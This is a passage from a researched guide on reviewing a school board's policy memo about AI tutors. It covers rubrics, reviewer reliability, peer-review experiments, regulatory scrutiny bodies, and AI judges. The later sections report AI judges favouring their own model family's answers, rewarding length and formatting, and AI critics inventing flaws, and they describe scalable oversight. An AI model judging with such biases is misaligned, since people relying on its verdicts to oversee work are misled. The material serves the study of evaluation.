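Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman used a form of the second approach. They had 41 untrained postgraduates score 27 reports, and the total scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with ratings by members of the research project. Giving more weight to evidence and reasoning lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.26. A second group, who first practised on a sample report, matched the members' ratings more closely. But the outside indicator was itself an opinion, so these results show whether novices agreed with more experienced judges, not whether either group was right.

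### Rubrics and comparisons of legal work

For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues deliberately produced answers of different quality. They used 30 tasks that former lawyers at large firms had written for Harvey, a legal AI company, such as rewriting a clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for potential jurors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task at three levels of quality, using prompts that differed only in whether they asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The model wrote 50 versions at each level so that the results didn't depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

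The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For one task, a lawyer scored an answer at each level using a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. For the next, the lawyer compared three answers in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. In all, they gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
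| How often one lawyer's judgments favoured the better answer (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Pairs of quality levels in the right order after pooling all lawyers' judgments | 57% | 91% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Pooling helped the comparisons so much because the lawyers' separate mistakes partly cancelled out. Each pair of quality levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If 17 independent judges each have a two-thirds chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time.

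Pooling judges' scores did not fix the rubrics' poor performance. When Yang and colleagues used a single criterion to compare answers from different levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, often because both answers had earned the point or both had missed it. Adding judges can't make such a criterion more informative. Another set of rubrics might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

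The answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so length may have influenced the lawyers' choices. To test this, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be the longer ones, then asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The lawyers' preference for the answer meant to be better fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model separates the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

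0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 before the change, and

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437 after it.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, so Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length. The model implies that lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments and nobody corrected the rubric scores for length.

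The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer answers, since a longer answer may cover more of the law, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers in other ways. Still, the study gives much stronger evidence that pairwise comparison is quick than that it detects quality better. A superintendent who compares memos should at least set a page limit.

### Five criteria that rise and fall together

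The consulting benchmark used a general rubric as well as its pass-or-fail questions. Former consultants scored each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision (whether calculations and other operations were correct), and format. Asthana and colleagues started with seven general criteria and extra ones for each type of task. An expert with more than 15 years in consulting then helped reduce these to five that were meant not to overlap.

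Scores on the five criteria were still correlated, from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution, with an average of about 0.60. Asthana and colleagues think the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five. If every correlation were exactly 0.60, a single overall factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.60) / 5, or 68%, of the variation in the scores. Five good marks are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent findings.

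The scores may overlap because the qualities really occur together, as when an agent starts with invented figures and so gets its calculations wrong too. Or the overlap may come from a *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression influences every mark. The study can't separate these explanations because one grader gave all five scores for each response.

Criteria that overlap can still catch different faults. Twelve responses passed at least 80% of the pass-or-fail questions but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, which was execution for five, data integrity for four and format for three. Analytical rigour and relevance were never the only criterion below 2, so dropping either would have changed fewer decisions than dropping one of the other three.

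### Finding halo effects and useless criteria

The superintendent can test for a halo effect by making two copies of the memo, identical except for one fault, such as a wrong total for the filter. A different group of readers scores each copy. The faulty copy should get a lower mark for accuracy. If its mark for alternatives is clearly lower too, the error has probably affected how readers judged the rest of the memo. With only a few readers, the difference could be due to chance.

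A cheaper way to check for a halo effect is to have a different reader score each criterion. If the marks for evidence and clarity then agree much less closely across a set of memos than when one reader gave both, a halo effect is a likely cause of the difference. Some of the difference will come from ordinary disagreement, because two readers seldom give identical marks even on the same criterion.

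Marks on a useless criterion have almost no relation to marks on the others. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues looked for this by calculating how strongly the marks on each criterion correlated with the marks on the rest. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.53 for six of the eight criteria, but 0.19 for accuracy and 0.09 for visuals.

A low correlation alone isn't a good reason to drop a criterion, since the criterion may measure something important that the others miss. Checking whether raters agree on it helps. When Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues averaged the marks of all 15 raters, the averages were very reliable for accuracy but not for visuals. The accuracy marks therefore seem to measure something separate, while the visuals marks were mostly noise, at least for these reports. Dropping visuals improved the consistency of three raters' total scores about as much as adding three more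 raters would have.

### A rubric for the memo

Pairwise comparison suits a superintendent who has several memos and wants to know which is best, especially if quality is hard to put into words. It would work well for choosing among five advisers who had each submitted a sample. Readers who favour a ban may pick the memo that recommends one, so it is safer to compare memos with the same recommendation. A rubric is better when there is only one memo, when the work must reach a minimum standard, or when the adviser needs to know what to improve. Readers can also combine the methods by first choosing between two drafts, then using the rubric to explain their choice.

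There is only one memo here, and the adviser will revise it, so a rubric makes more sense. It can be short because the fact-check already covered the figures and citations. The last column shows the scores for the adviser's first draft.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | Discusses AI in schools without advising the board | Covers every grade, enforcement, cost and exceptions | 2: nothing on students with disabilities |
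| Reasoning from evidence | Recommendation doesn't follow from the studies | Explains why each main study applies to these students and tools | 1: applies a trial of older students to sixth-graders |
| Alternatives | Mentions only the recommended option | Assesses serious rivals and says what would change the choice | 1: mentions other districts' policies but doesn't assess them |
| Uncertainty | Presents predictions as facts | Gives consistent, dated probabilities with reasons | 1: its probabilities contradict one another |
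| Usable by the board | A board member couldn't tell what to vote on | Decision, costs and next steps are clear on the first page | 3 |

The total is 8 out of 15, but the superintendent should not rely on it. A draft that scored 0 for reasoning and 3 for everything else would total 12 and still be unfit to use. The superintendent would do better to set a rule before reading, such as returning any memo that scores below 2 for reasoning or alternatives. This draft goes back under that rule, and the adviser knows to start with the evidence on younger students and the case for tutors that withhold answers.

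## Organising the review: how many reviewers, and how independent

The first draft went back to the adviser because it scored 1 for reasoning and 1 for alternatives. Another reader might have given it a 2 for both, and it would have gone to the board. The superintendent needs to know how far a verdict depends on who gives it, and whether adding readers solves the problem.

### How much each extra reader helps

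The 15 essay markers who scored 64 intelligence reports against ODNI's standards first spent two hours practising on sample reports and discussing their differences. They then scored all 64 reports separately over four days. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the markers. A single marker's scores reached only 0.366. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one between 0.60 and 0.74 is good.

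Averaging several readers' scores gives a more reliable result, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the improvement. If one reader's scores have reliability r, the average of n comparable readers has reliability

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For three readers, this gives 3 × 0.366 / (1 + 2 × 0.366) = 0.634. The table compares the formula's predictions with what the researchers measured.

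| Number of readers | Measured reliability | Spearman–Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | (starting value) |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

The formula fits well, though it slightly overestimates the figures for pairs and trios. The measured figures for small groups are averages over every possible group of that size, and the groups varied a lot. For pairs, the 95% interval ran from about 0.20 to 0.80, so if an organisation relies on two readers, its results depend heavily on which two it picks.

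The researchers recommend at least three readers. By the formula, seven readers would be needed to reach 0.80 and sixteen to reach 0.90, so the first few readers provide most of the benefit. Improving the rubric can also be cheaper than adding readers. Without the criterion on charts and tables, three readers reached 0.759, nearly the figure for six readers using the full rubric.

The superintendent can't calculate any of this from the 8, 8, 7 and 8 that the four principals gave the memo. If they give every memo a 7 or an 8, their marks will always be close together but won't distinguish good memos from bad ones. To measure their reliability, the superintendent would have to give them several memos of varying quality.

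### Practising on a sample first

Training reviewers may help as much as adding more of them. In their 2018 study, Marcoci and colleagues followed the 41 untrained postgraduates with a second group of 36, who spent 45 minutes in twos and threes reading a sample report and agreeing on how to score it. Each person then scored a new report alone. Their scores correlated with the project members' ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.29 for the untrained group. The reliability of three readers' average score rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

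These gains probably overstate the effect of training. The researchers chose the 13 reports for the second experiment because untrained readers had disagreed about them most, and agreement on such reports would probably have improved somewhat even without training. People who had practised together also scored the same report, so they may have shared an interpretation that another group would have rejected. With so few reports, the second reliability figure is also very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero. But 45 minutes is not long, and scoring a practice memo would at least show the principals whether they understand "assesses serious rivals" in the same way.

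### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers of scientific papers have far more experience than these postgraduates, but they also disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same random tenth of its submissions, without telling reviewers which papers were duplicated. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, larger experiment, from 2021.

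| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Expected share if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

If the conference had repeated its reviews with different people, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. The 2021 disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Excluding these papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 27%.

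Many of the splits were close calls. Committees could mark a decision as one that might go either way, and counting these cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions. So even when a superintendent's four principals all agree, four others might all agree on the opposite.

The committees were worst at picking out the best work. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

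### Whether high scores went to better papers

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept papers based on the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but have little to do with quality. It may even be better for reviewers to make different mistakes rather than the same ones, since then no type of paper is rejected every time.

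As a rough check on the 2014 reviewers' judgments, Cortes and Lawrence looked up each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

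Later conferences show a similar pattern. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of about 0.09 to 0.10 for papers NeurIPS accepted from 2021 to 2023, and about 0.15 for ICLR, another machine learning conference. But *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 across 126 papers, some accepted and some rejected.

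The difference arises partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken the correlation. The figure for the mixed group may also overstate how well the reviewers judged the papers, because a paper gets more attention once a leading conference has accepted it. Citations are a poor measure of quality anyway, since they also depend on how fashionable a paper's topic is and how well known its authors are.

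For the school district, this evidence supports using a panel to reject a poor memo, but it gives much less reason to trust a panel's ranking of three good memos.

### When reviewers share a mistake

Reliability estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula reflects anything that readers' scores have in common, not only the quality they are trying to measure. If a confident tone impresses all of them, their shared preference for it raises the estimate.

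Suppose the marks that readers give to different memos vary for three reasons. The memos' real quality contributes 3 units of variance (a measure of spread), their tone contributes another 3 because it sways every reader equally, and each reader's private quirks contribute 7. Two readers' marks then have a correlation of (3 + 3) / 13, or 0.46. By Spearman–Brown, the average mark of ten readers has a reliability of 0.90, which looks excellent. But its correlation with real quality is only

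√(3 / (3 + 3 + 0.7)) = 0.67.

Averaging has cut the effect of the quirks from 7 to 0.7 but has not changed the effect of tone. Even with a thousand readers, the correlation could not exceed √(3/6), or about 0.71.

The same problem can be expressed as a number of independent reviewers. If each reviewer's error has variance σ² and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n reviewers has variance

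(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With independent reviewers, it would be σ² divided by their number. The *effective number* of independent reviewers is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In the example, 3 of each reader's 10 units of error come from tone, so ρ is 0.3. Ten such readers count as 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent readers. Adding more readers can never raise that number above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

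| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that the upper limit on the precision and value of such information is often remarkably low. The formula also applies to AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reported tests in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones.

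The superintendent can't calculate ρ for opinions about the memo without knowing the right answers, but can estimate it roughly from questions that do have answers. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in an old memo and two principals each miss ten. If their mistakes were independent, they would have about five misses in common. If they have nine in common, ρ is 0.8 and the second principal adds very little. People who overlook the same factual errors won't necessarily misjudge the same arguments, but that result would be a good reason to look for a different second reader.

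### Scoring before discussing

Reviewers can also become less independent during the review. If the most senior principal speaks first, the other three may adjust their marks, and the panel ends up with something closer to one opinion than four. As a simple precaution, everyone can hand in written scores and reasons before anyone talks.

Discussion made little difference to agreement between the NeurIPS committees. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 in the first reviews and 0.586 after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a study of medical grant proposals in which panel discussion did not improve reliability.

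Judging by the 2014 figures, discussion may even make a panel look more reliable than it is. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in a reviewer's score, after correcting for harsh and lenient markers, was opinion that the paper's other reviewers did not share. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two reviewers of the same paper. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should then have had a correlation of 0.75, but the actual figure was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which would bring their scores closer together without bringing them closer to the other committee's. Cortes and Lawrence saw no conflict between the two estimates, but they compared the 0.55 with the figure for single reviewers.

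Discussion is still useful for sharing facts. In some of the 2021 splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw. They didn't settle such cases by averaging. If one principal notices that the memo's main trial covered only high school students, three higher marks from people who missed it shouldn't outweigh that.

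The principals could therefore score alone, meet to compare the specific faults they found, then revise their scores if they want to. The superintendent should keep both sets of scores. Marcoci and colleagues describe a similar routine at ODNI, where two evaluators assess each report independently and discuss their assessments, and a third person checks the result.

### Hiding the author and the result

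Reviewers who know who wrote the memo may all lean the same way, which is another source of correlated errors. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites several studies in which reviewers who could see who wrote a paper were biased by the authors' gender or the prestige of their institutions. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a comparison of 1,051 articles in 28 economics journals. The journals that showed reviewers the authors' names published more articles that had little impact. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the journals may have differed in other ways.

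Both NeurIPS experiments hid the authors' names, and the committees still disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Anonymity removes one bias but doesn't make quality easier to judge.

In a small district, everyone may recognise the adviser's writing style. The superintendent can at least keep quiet about favouring a ban, since that preference could influence every reviewer. Someone also has to check the adviser for conflicts of interest, such as a contract with a software vendor, but that person need not score the argument.

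Anyone who reviews the memo after the ban has started should score it before seeing any test results, to avoid outcome bias.

### Appointing a critic

Reviewers who broadly agree with a memo may not look hard for reasons to reject it, so an organisation can assign someone to look for them. A *devil's advocate* builds the best case against the favoured view. A *red team* is a group that attacks a plan as an opponent would, for example by working out how students would get round the filter.

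Intelligence agencies recommend both, but there is little evidence for them. A US government primer lists them among 12 structured techniques for analysts. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review by Coulthart, who found research on only six of the 12 and credible research on only three. Just one of those three had consistently worked in experiments.

The evidence is better for giving people a specific opposing argument to consider, which seemed to help the specialists who checked claims in AI-written reports. That suggests giving the critic a narrow, concrete task. A critic asked to "make the strongest case for allowing tutors that withhold answers in grades 6 to 8" will produce an argument the board can compare with the memo, while one asked to "find problems with this memo" will produce a long list of quibbles.

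A critic whose job is to object will always find an objection, so the memo should be judged by whether the adviser can answer the objections. The adviser should reply in writing to each main point, and someone other than the adviser or the critic should judge the replies. The critic also needs the process record, the list of exclusions and enough time to use them, so the memo should not arrive the evening before the vote.

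### Choosing reviewers who differ

The effective-number formula gives a strong reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds. Suppose the errors of two principals have a correlation of 0.5, because principals have similar training and face similar problems, while the errors of a principal and a parent have a correlation of 0.1.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
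| Six principals | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| One principal and one parent | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Three principals and three parents | 0.26 | 2.6 |

The last row assumes that parents' errors also correlate at 0.5 with one another. On these figures, one principal and one parent are worth slightly more than six principals. The correlations are invented, but *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar difference among AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across different families.

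The calculation assumes that everyone is equally accurate. A parent who has never read a study of learning may make different mistakes from a principal but many more of them, so adding that parent's score for "reasoning from evidence" could make the average less accurate. Reviewers who know the subject but disagree about it are a better choice. For this memo, they might include a researcher who expects AI tutors to help children, one who expects them to do harm, and a teacher who has tried to enforce a phone ban.

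A mixed panel will usually agree less than a uniform one, which can look like a failure even when no reviewer has made an error. If the two researchers accept the same evidence but differ on how much lost practice matters, averaging their scores hides the choice the board has to make. The superintendent should report both views and explain why they differ.

### Official reviewers of policy analysis

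Some governments have permanent bodies that review policy analysis before a decision. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines every draft *impact assessment*, the document in which the European Commission analyses a problem, the options and their likely effects. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, the Board has nine full-time members, four of them from outside the Commission. They normally serve a single three-year term, so they don't have to seek reappointment.

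The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, officials must revise the assessment and submit it again. After two negative opinions, only a Commission vice-president can put the proposal forward for a decision. The Board doesn't judge the policy itself. It publishes its opinion once the Commission has adopted the proposal.

In its opinion on a package of tax changes, *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that the draft did not analyse the problem behind some of the measures or clearly justify the range of options. The Board also wanted evidence for particular assumptions, such as a 5% cost reduction from one change, and a test of how the results would vary if those assumptions were wrong. A reviewer of the school memo could ask for much the same.

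Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee does similar work with independent experts from business and universities. It rates assessments green if they are fit for purpose and red if they are not. The rating applies to the analysis and evidence, not to the policy (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026), and ministers can go ahead with a red-rated proposal. When an assessment falls short, the committee can send the department an initial review notice, which gives officials a chance to correct the assessment before the formal rating.

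These notices seem to change the work. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. Only 70% were good enough for a green rating when departments first submitted them, but 95% had one by the end, and six finished red. So about five in six of those that initially fell short were acceptable after revision.

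The second opinions of the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board suggest the same. Its *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* gives a resubmitted assessment of rules on sustainable finance a "positive with reservations" opinion. In both systems, though, the reviewers who asked for the changes also judged whether the changes were good enough, so officials may have learned what satisfies the reviewers without improving the analysis much. A fairer test would give both versions to new readers who don't know which came first. The superintendent could do this with the adviser's two drafts, provided they are about the same length.

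Regular review hasn't guaranteed rising standards. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) describes a "disappointing decline" in quality across 174 assessments since 2020. In Sweden, the national scrutiny council found only 41% of assessments acceptable in 2025, down from about 60% in recent years, according to Regelrådet's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026). Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) describes the EU Board's finding that the Commission's evaluations of existing laws reached their lowest quality ever in 2024. Many relied on the opinions of small groups of people who had chosen to respond. These results can't be compared between countries, because each body sets its own standard and reviews different kinds of proposals.

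In the United States, the economists Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin scored agencies' published analyses from outside government. Their scorecard for major regulations proposed in 2008 has 12 questions, each worth up to five points. The questions cover how good the analysis is, how easily the public can follow it, and whether the agency used it in making its decision. They found that quality varied widely and was generally low. Unlike a negative opinion, a scorecard can't stop a badly argued rule, but it lets outsiders compare agencies. It also covers whether the agency used the analysis, which a review before the decision can't assess.

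### Keeping the review from being skipped

A reviewer's power depends on whether decision makers can bypass it. In 2025 the European Commission presented ten "omnibus" packages, which change several laws at once to simplify them. The Commission handled these packages differently from ordinary legislation, according to Regelrådet's *RegWatchEurope scrutiny of the omnibus for simplification process* (2026). In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, issued recommendations about proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, and closed the cases the following June (*Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules*, 2026).

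On 28 April 2026, the Commission's president decided that the Board's opinions on omnibus packages would no longer be positive or negative. The Board met the next day to discuss the tax package. In its opinion, it noted "the need for substantial improvements" and told officials to revise the report, but its overall verdict was "not qualified". Also on 28 April, the Commission published wider changes to its rules on impact assessments. Civic Space Watch's *EU* reports that campaign groups fear new exemptions for urgent proposals could be used to avoid assessments altogether.

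Some proposals are urgent, and a three-month review is useless to a board that votes next month. But the people who want a proposal adopted often also decide whether it is urgent. The school board could set a minimum review in advance, perhaps three readers and one week, and require a public vote to go below it. If the board receives the reviewers' written opinion with the memo, members can still approve a ban that the reviewers found poorly argued, but they will have to explain why.

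## Using AI systems as reviewers

A small district may not have three readers and a week for every memo. A language model can read the memo in seconds, as often as needed, and return a score with reasons. Researchers call a model used this way an *AI judge*. How much the superintendent can rely on an AI judge depends mostly on which faults it misses.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. These contain the assignment, the work to be judged, the criteria, and the form the verdict should take, such as a score from 0 to 3 on each criterion or a choice between two drafts. They may also include a reference answer or examples that people have already marked.

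An AI judge's scores depend on its instructions, including the scale it is told to use. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares three software tools that measure "faithfulness" (how closely an answer keeps to its source). One uses a scale from 1 to 5, another 0 or 1, and the third yes or no, so nobody can compare their results. The same judge can also score the same answer differently on two runs. A district that wants to compare this year's memos with last year's should therefore keep the model and instructions fixed, and rescore a few old memos whenever either changes.

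To calibrate a judge, the superintendent gives it work that people have already scored and compares the results. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead. Suppose the principals accepted 90 of 100 old memos and the AI judge accepts all 100. They agree 90% of the time, but the judge can't tell a good memo from a bad one. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side accepts. Here both are 0.9, so κ is 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on chatbot answers and found that "85% agreement" with people meant a κ of only about 0.48, though the 85% also left out comparisons that people had called ties.

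*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, checks its AI judges by having them also mark three control answers for each case: the official solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The superintendent could run a similar check by asking the judge to score a good memo about bus routes as if it were advice on chatbots. If the memo scores well, the judge is rewarding polish.

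### Agreement with experts

Experts often disagree about open-ended work, so an AI judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how well they agree with one another. Several recent studies measured both kinds of agreement.

In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, scored 72 research ideas. *GDPval* (2025) had experts from many occupations choose between finished pieces of professional work and trained a model to make the same choices. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts compare each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. *LP-Eval* (2026) had two legal experts score short statements of law. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 managers rated ten AI-written business decisions on four qualities.

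| Work | AI judge with experts | Experts with one another | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | 0.59 | 0.57 | Correlation |
| Professional work | 66% | 71% | Same choice |
| Research reports | 68% | 58% | Same choice |
| Statements of law | 0.91 and 0.93 | 0.94 | Chance-corrected agreement |
| Business decisions | 0.72 | 0.16 | Rank correlation |

In the first four rows, the AI judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert would. The third row's lead of ten points could easily be luck because there are so few reports.

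The last row is not a like-for-like comparison. The 0.72 is the judge's correlation with the average of all 16 managers, while the 0.16 is for two managers at a time. Averaging removes individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with an average than with a person, and *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns against reading such a gap as proof that the AI judge did better. If two managers correlate at 0.158, one manager should correlate with the average of the other 15 at roughly

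0.158 × √(15 / (1 + 14 × 0.158)) = 0.34.

The judge's figure is still higher, but the comparison is with 0.34 rather than 0.16. The managers also gave almost everything high marks, averaging 4.6 out of 5 against the judge's 3.5, so there was little variation in their scores for them to agree on.

Other results vary widely. On public policy questions, the subject closest to the memo, *PolicyLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between an AI judge and PhD candidates using the same rubric. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.375 between lawyers' rankings of the legal work in JudgmentBench and the rankings from GPT-5.4's pairwise comparisons. Measured agreement can depend as much on the standard used for comparison as on the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of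 the time.

### Faults that good agreement can hide

An AI reviewer can agree closely with experts on total scores and still judge the argument itself poorly. In *InsightPro*, Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, which was also the hardest for the experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. Even with the correct legal analysis in its instructions, GPT-4o gave higher marks than the official committee. The two roughly agreed about style, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee listed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

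The good result for statements of law comes from only one of the three models in *LP-Eval*, as the other two gave every statement full marks. The third produced the figures in the table, but it missed a difference the experts had noticed between statements from well-established cases and those from recent ones.

An AI judge can also match the majority and miss a reasonable minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers using the official grading rules and a model answer. The rules didn't cover answers that reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the AI judges, 22 gave scores in or near the higher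 range, and none consistently gave scores in the lower one.

Three leading AI judges agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), largely because they all took the same side. The school district's equivalent of the third examiner might be a board member who thinks early familiarity with AI matters more than lost practice. Ten AI judges could unanimously approve the memo without any of them raising that view.

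### Biases and corrections

Some AI judges favour longer answers, but the size of this bias depends heavily on the judge and the test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though they may simply have been better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) therefore compared answers with padded versions of themselves, which a fair judge would call a tie. Three of five judges favoured the longer version, by 24 to 44 percentage points. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.

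**Order.** In pairwise comparisons, some judges favour an answer because of its position. The least biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split between positions, while the most biased chose one position about 69% of the time. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested older open-weight models and found that swapping the order changed 55% of verdicts. Running the judge again in the same order doesn't help, because a biased judge can repeat the same mistake very consistently.

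**Style.** Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. On a sample of 30 pairs with identical content, four of the five judges chose the version with formatting such as headings and bullet points 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. There is much less evidence on confident wording. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples of two Llama models marking down sensible job interview answers that began with "I try to". An adviser who admits doubts could lose marks in the same way, so the superintendent should have the judge score a hedged and an unhedged version of the same paragraph.

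**AI reviewers may favour answers from their own model family.** Ansari and colleagues found that all eight models they tested ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did on average. The mean gap was 1.22 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2.94. Hiding the models' names did not remove the bias, and dropping the rubric made little difference. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which model's ranking was most medically sound. Awuni and colleagues found a smaller preference, of 6.7 percentage points, for text by other models from the judge's family. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

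In the best-tested correction, the judge reasons step by step and scores each answer on a rubric, then repeats the process with the answers in reverse order. If the two runs disagree, the result counts as a tie. In Soumik's tests on chatbot answers, this method raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. A detailed rubric also raised agreement on the statements of law from 0.85 to 0.91.

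None of this removes a judge's preference for text from its own model family, so Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from different families. If the adviser used one company's model for research or drafting, the reviewer should be another company's model. Giving the judge plain text with a page limit removes most differences in formatting and some in length.

### AI-written critiques and debate

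An AI system can also help a person judge instead of giving the verdict itself. AI researchers call this *scalable oversight*, because they hope it will let people judge work they could not judge well alone. Its two most tested forms are critiques and debate.

In a critique, a model lists the faults it finds in a piece of work, and a person or a weaker model decides whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist.

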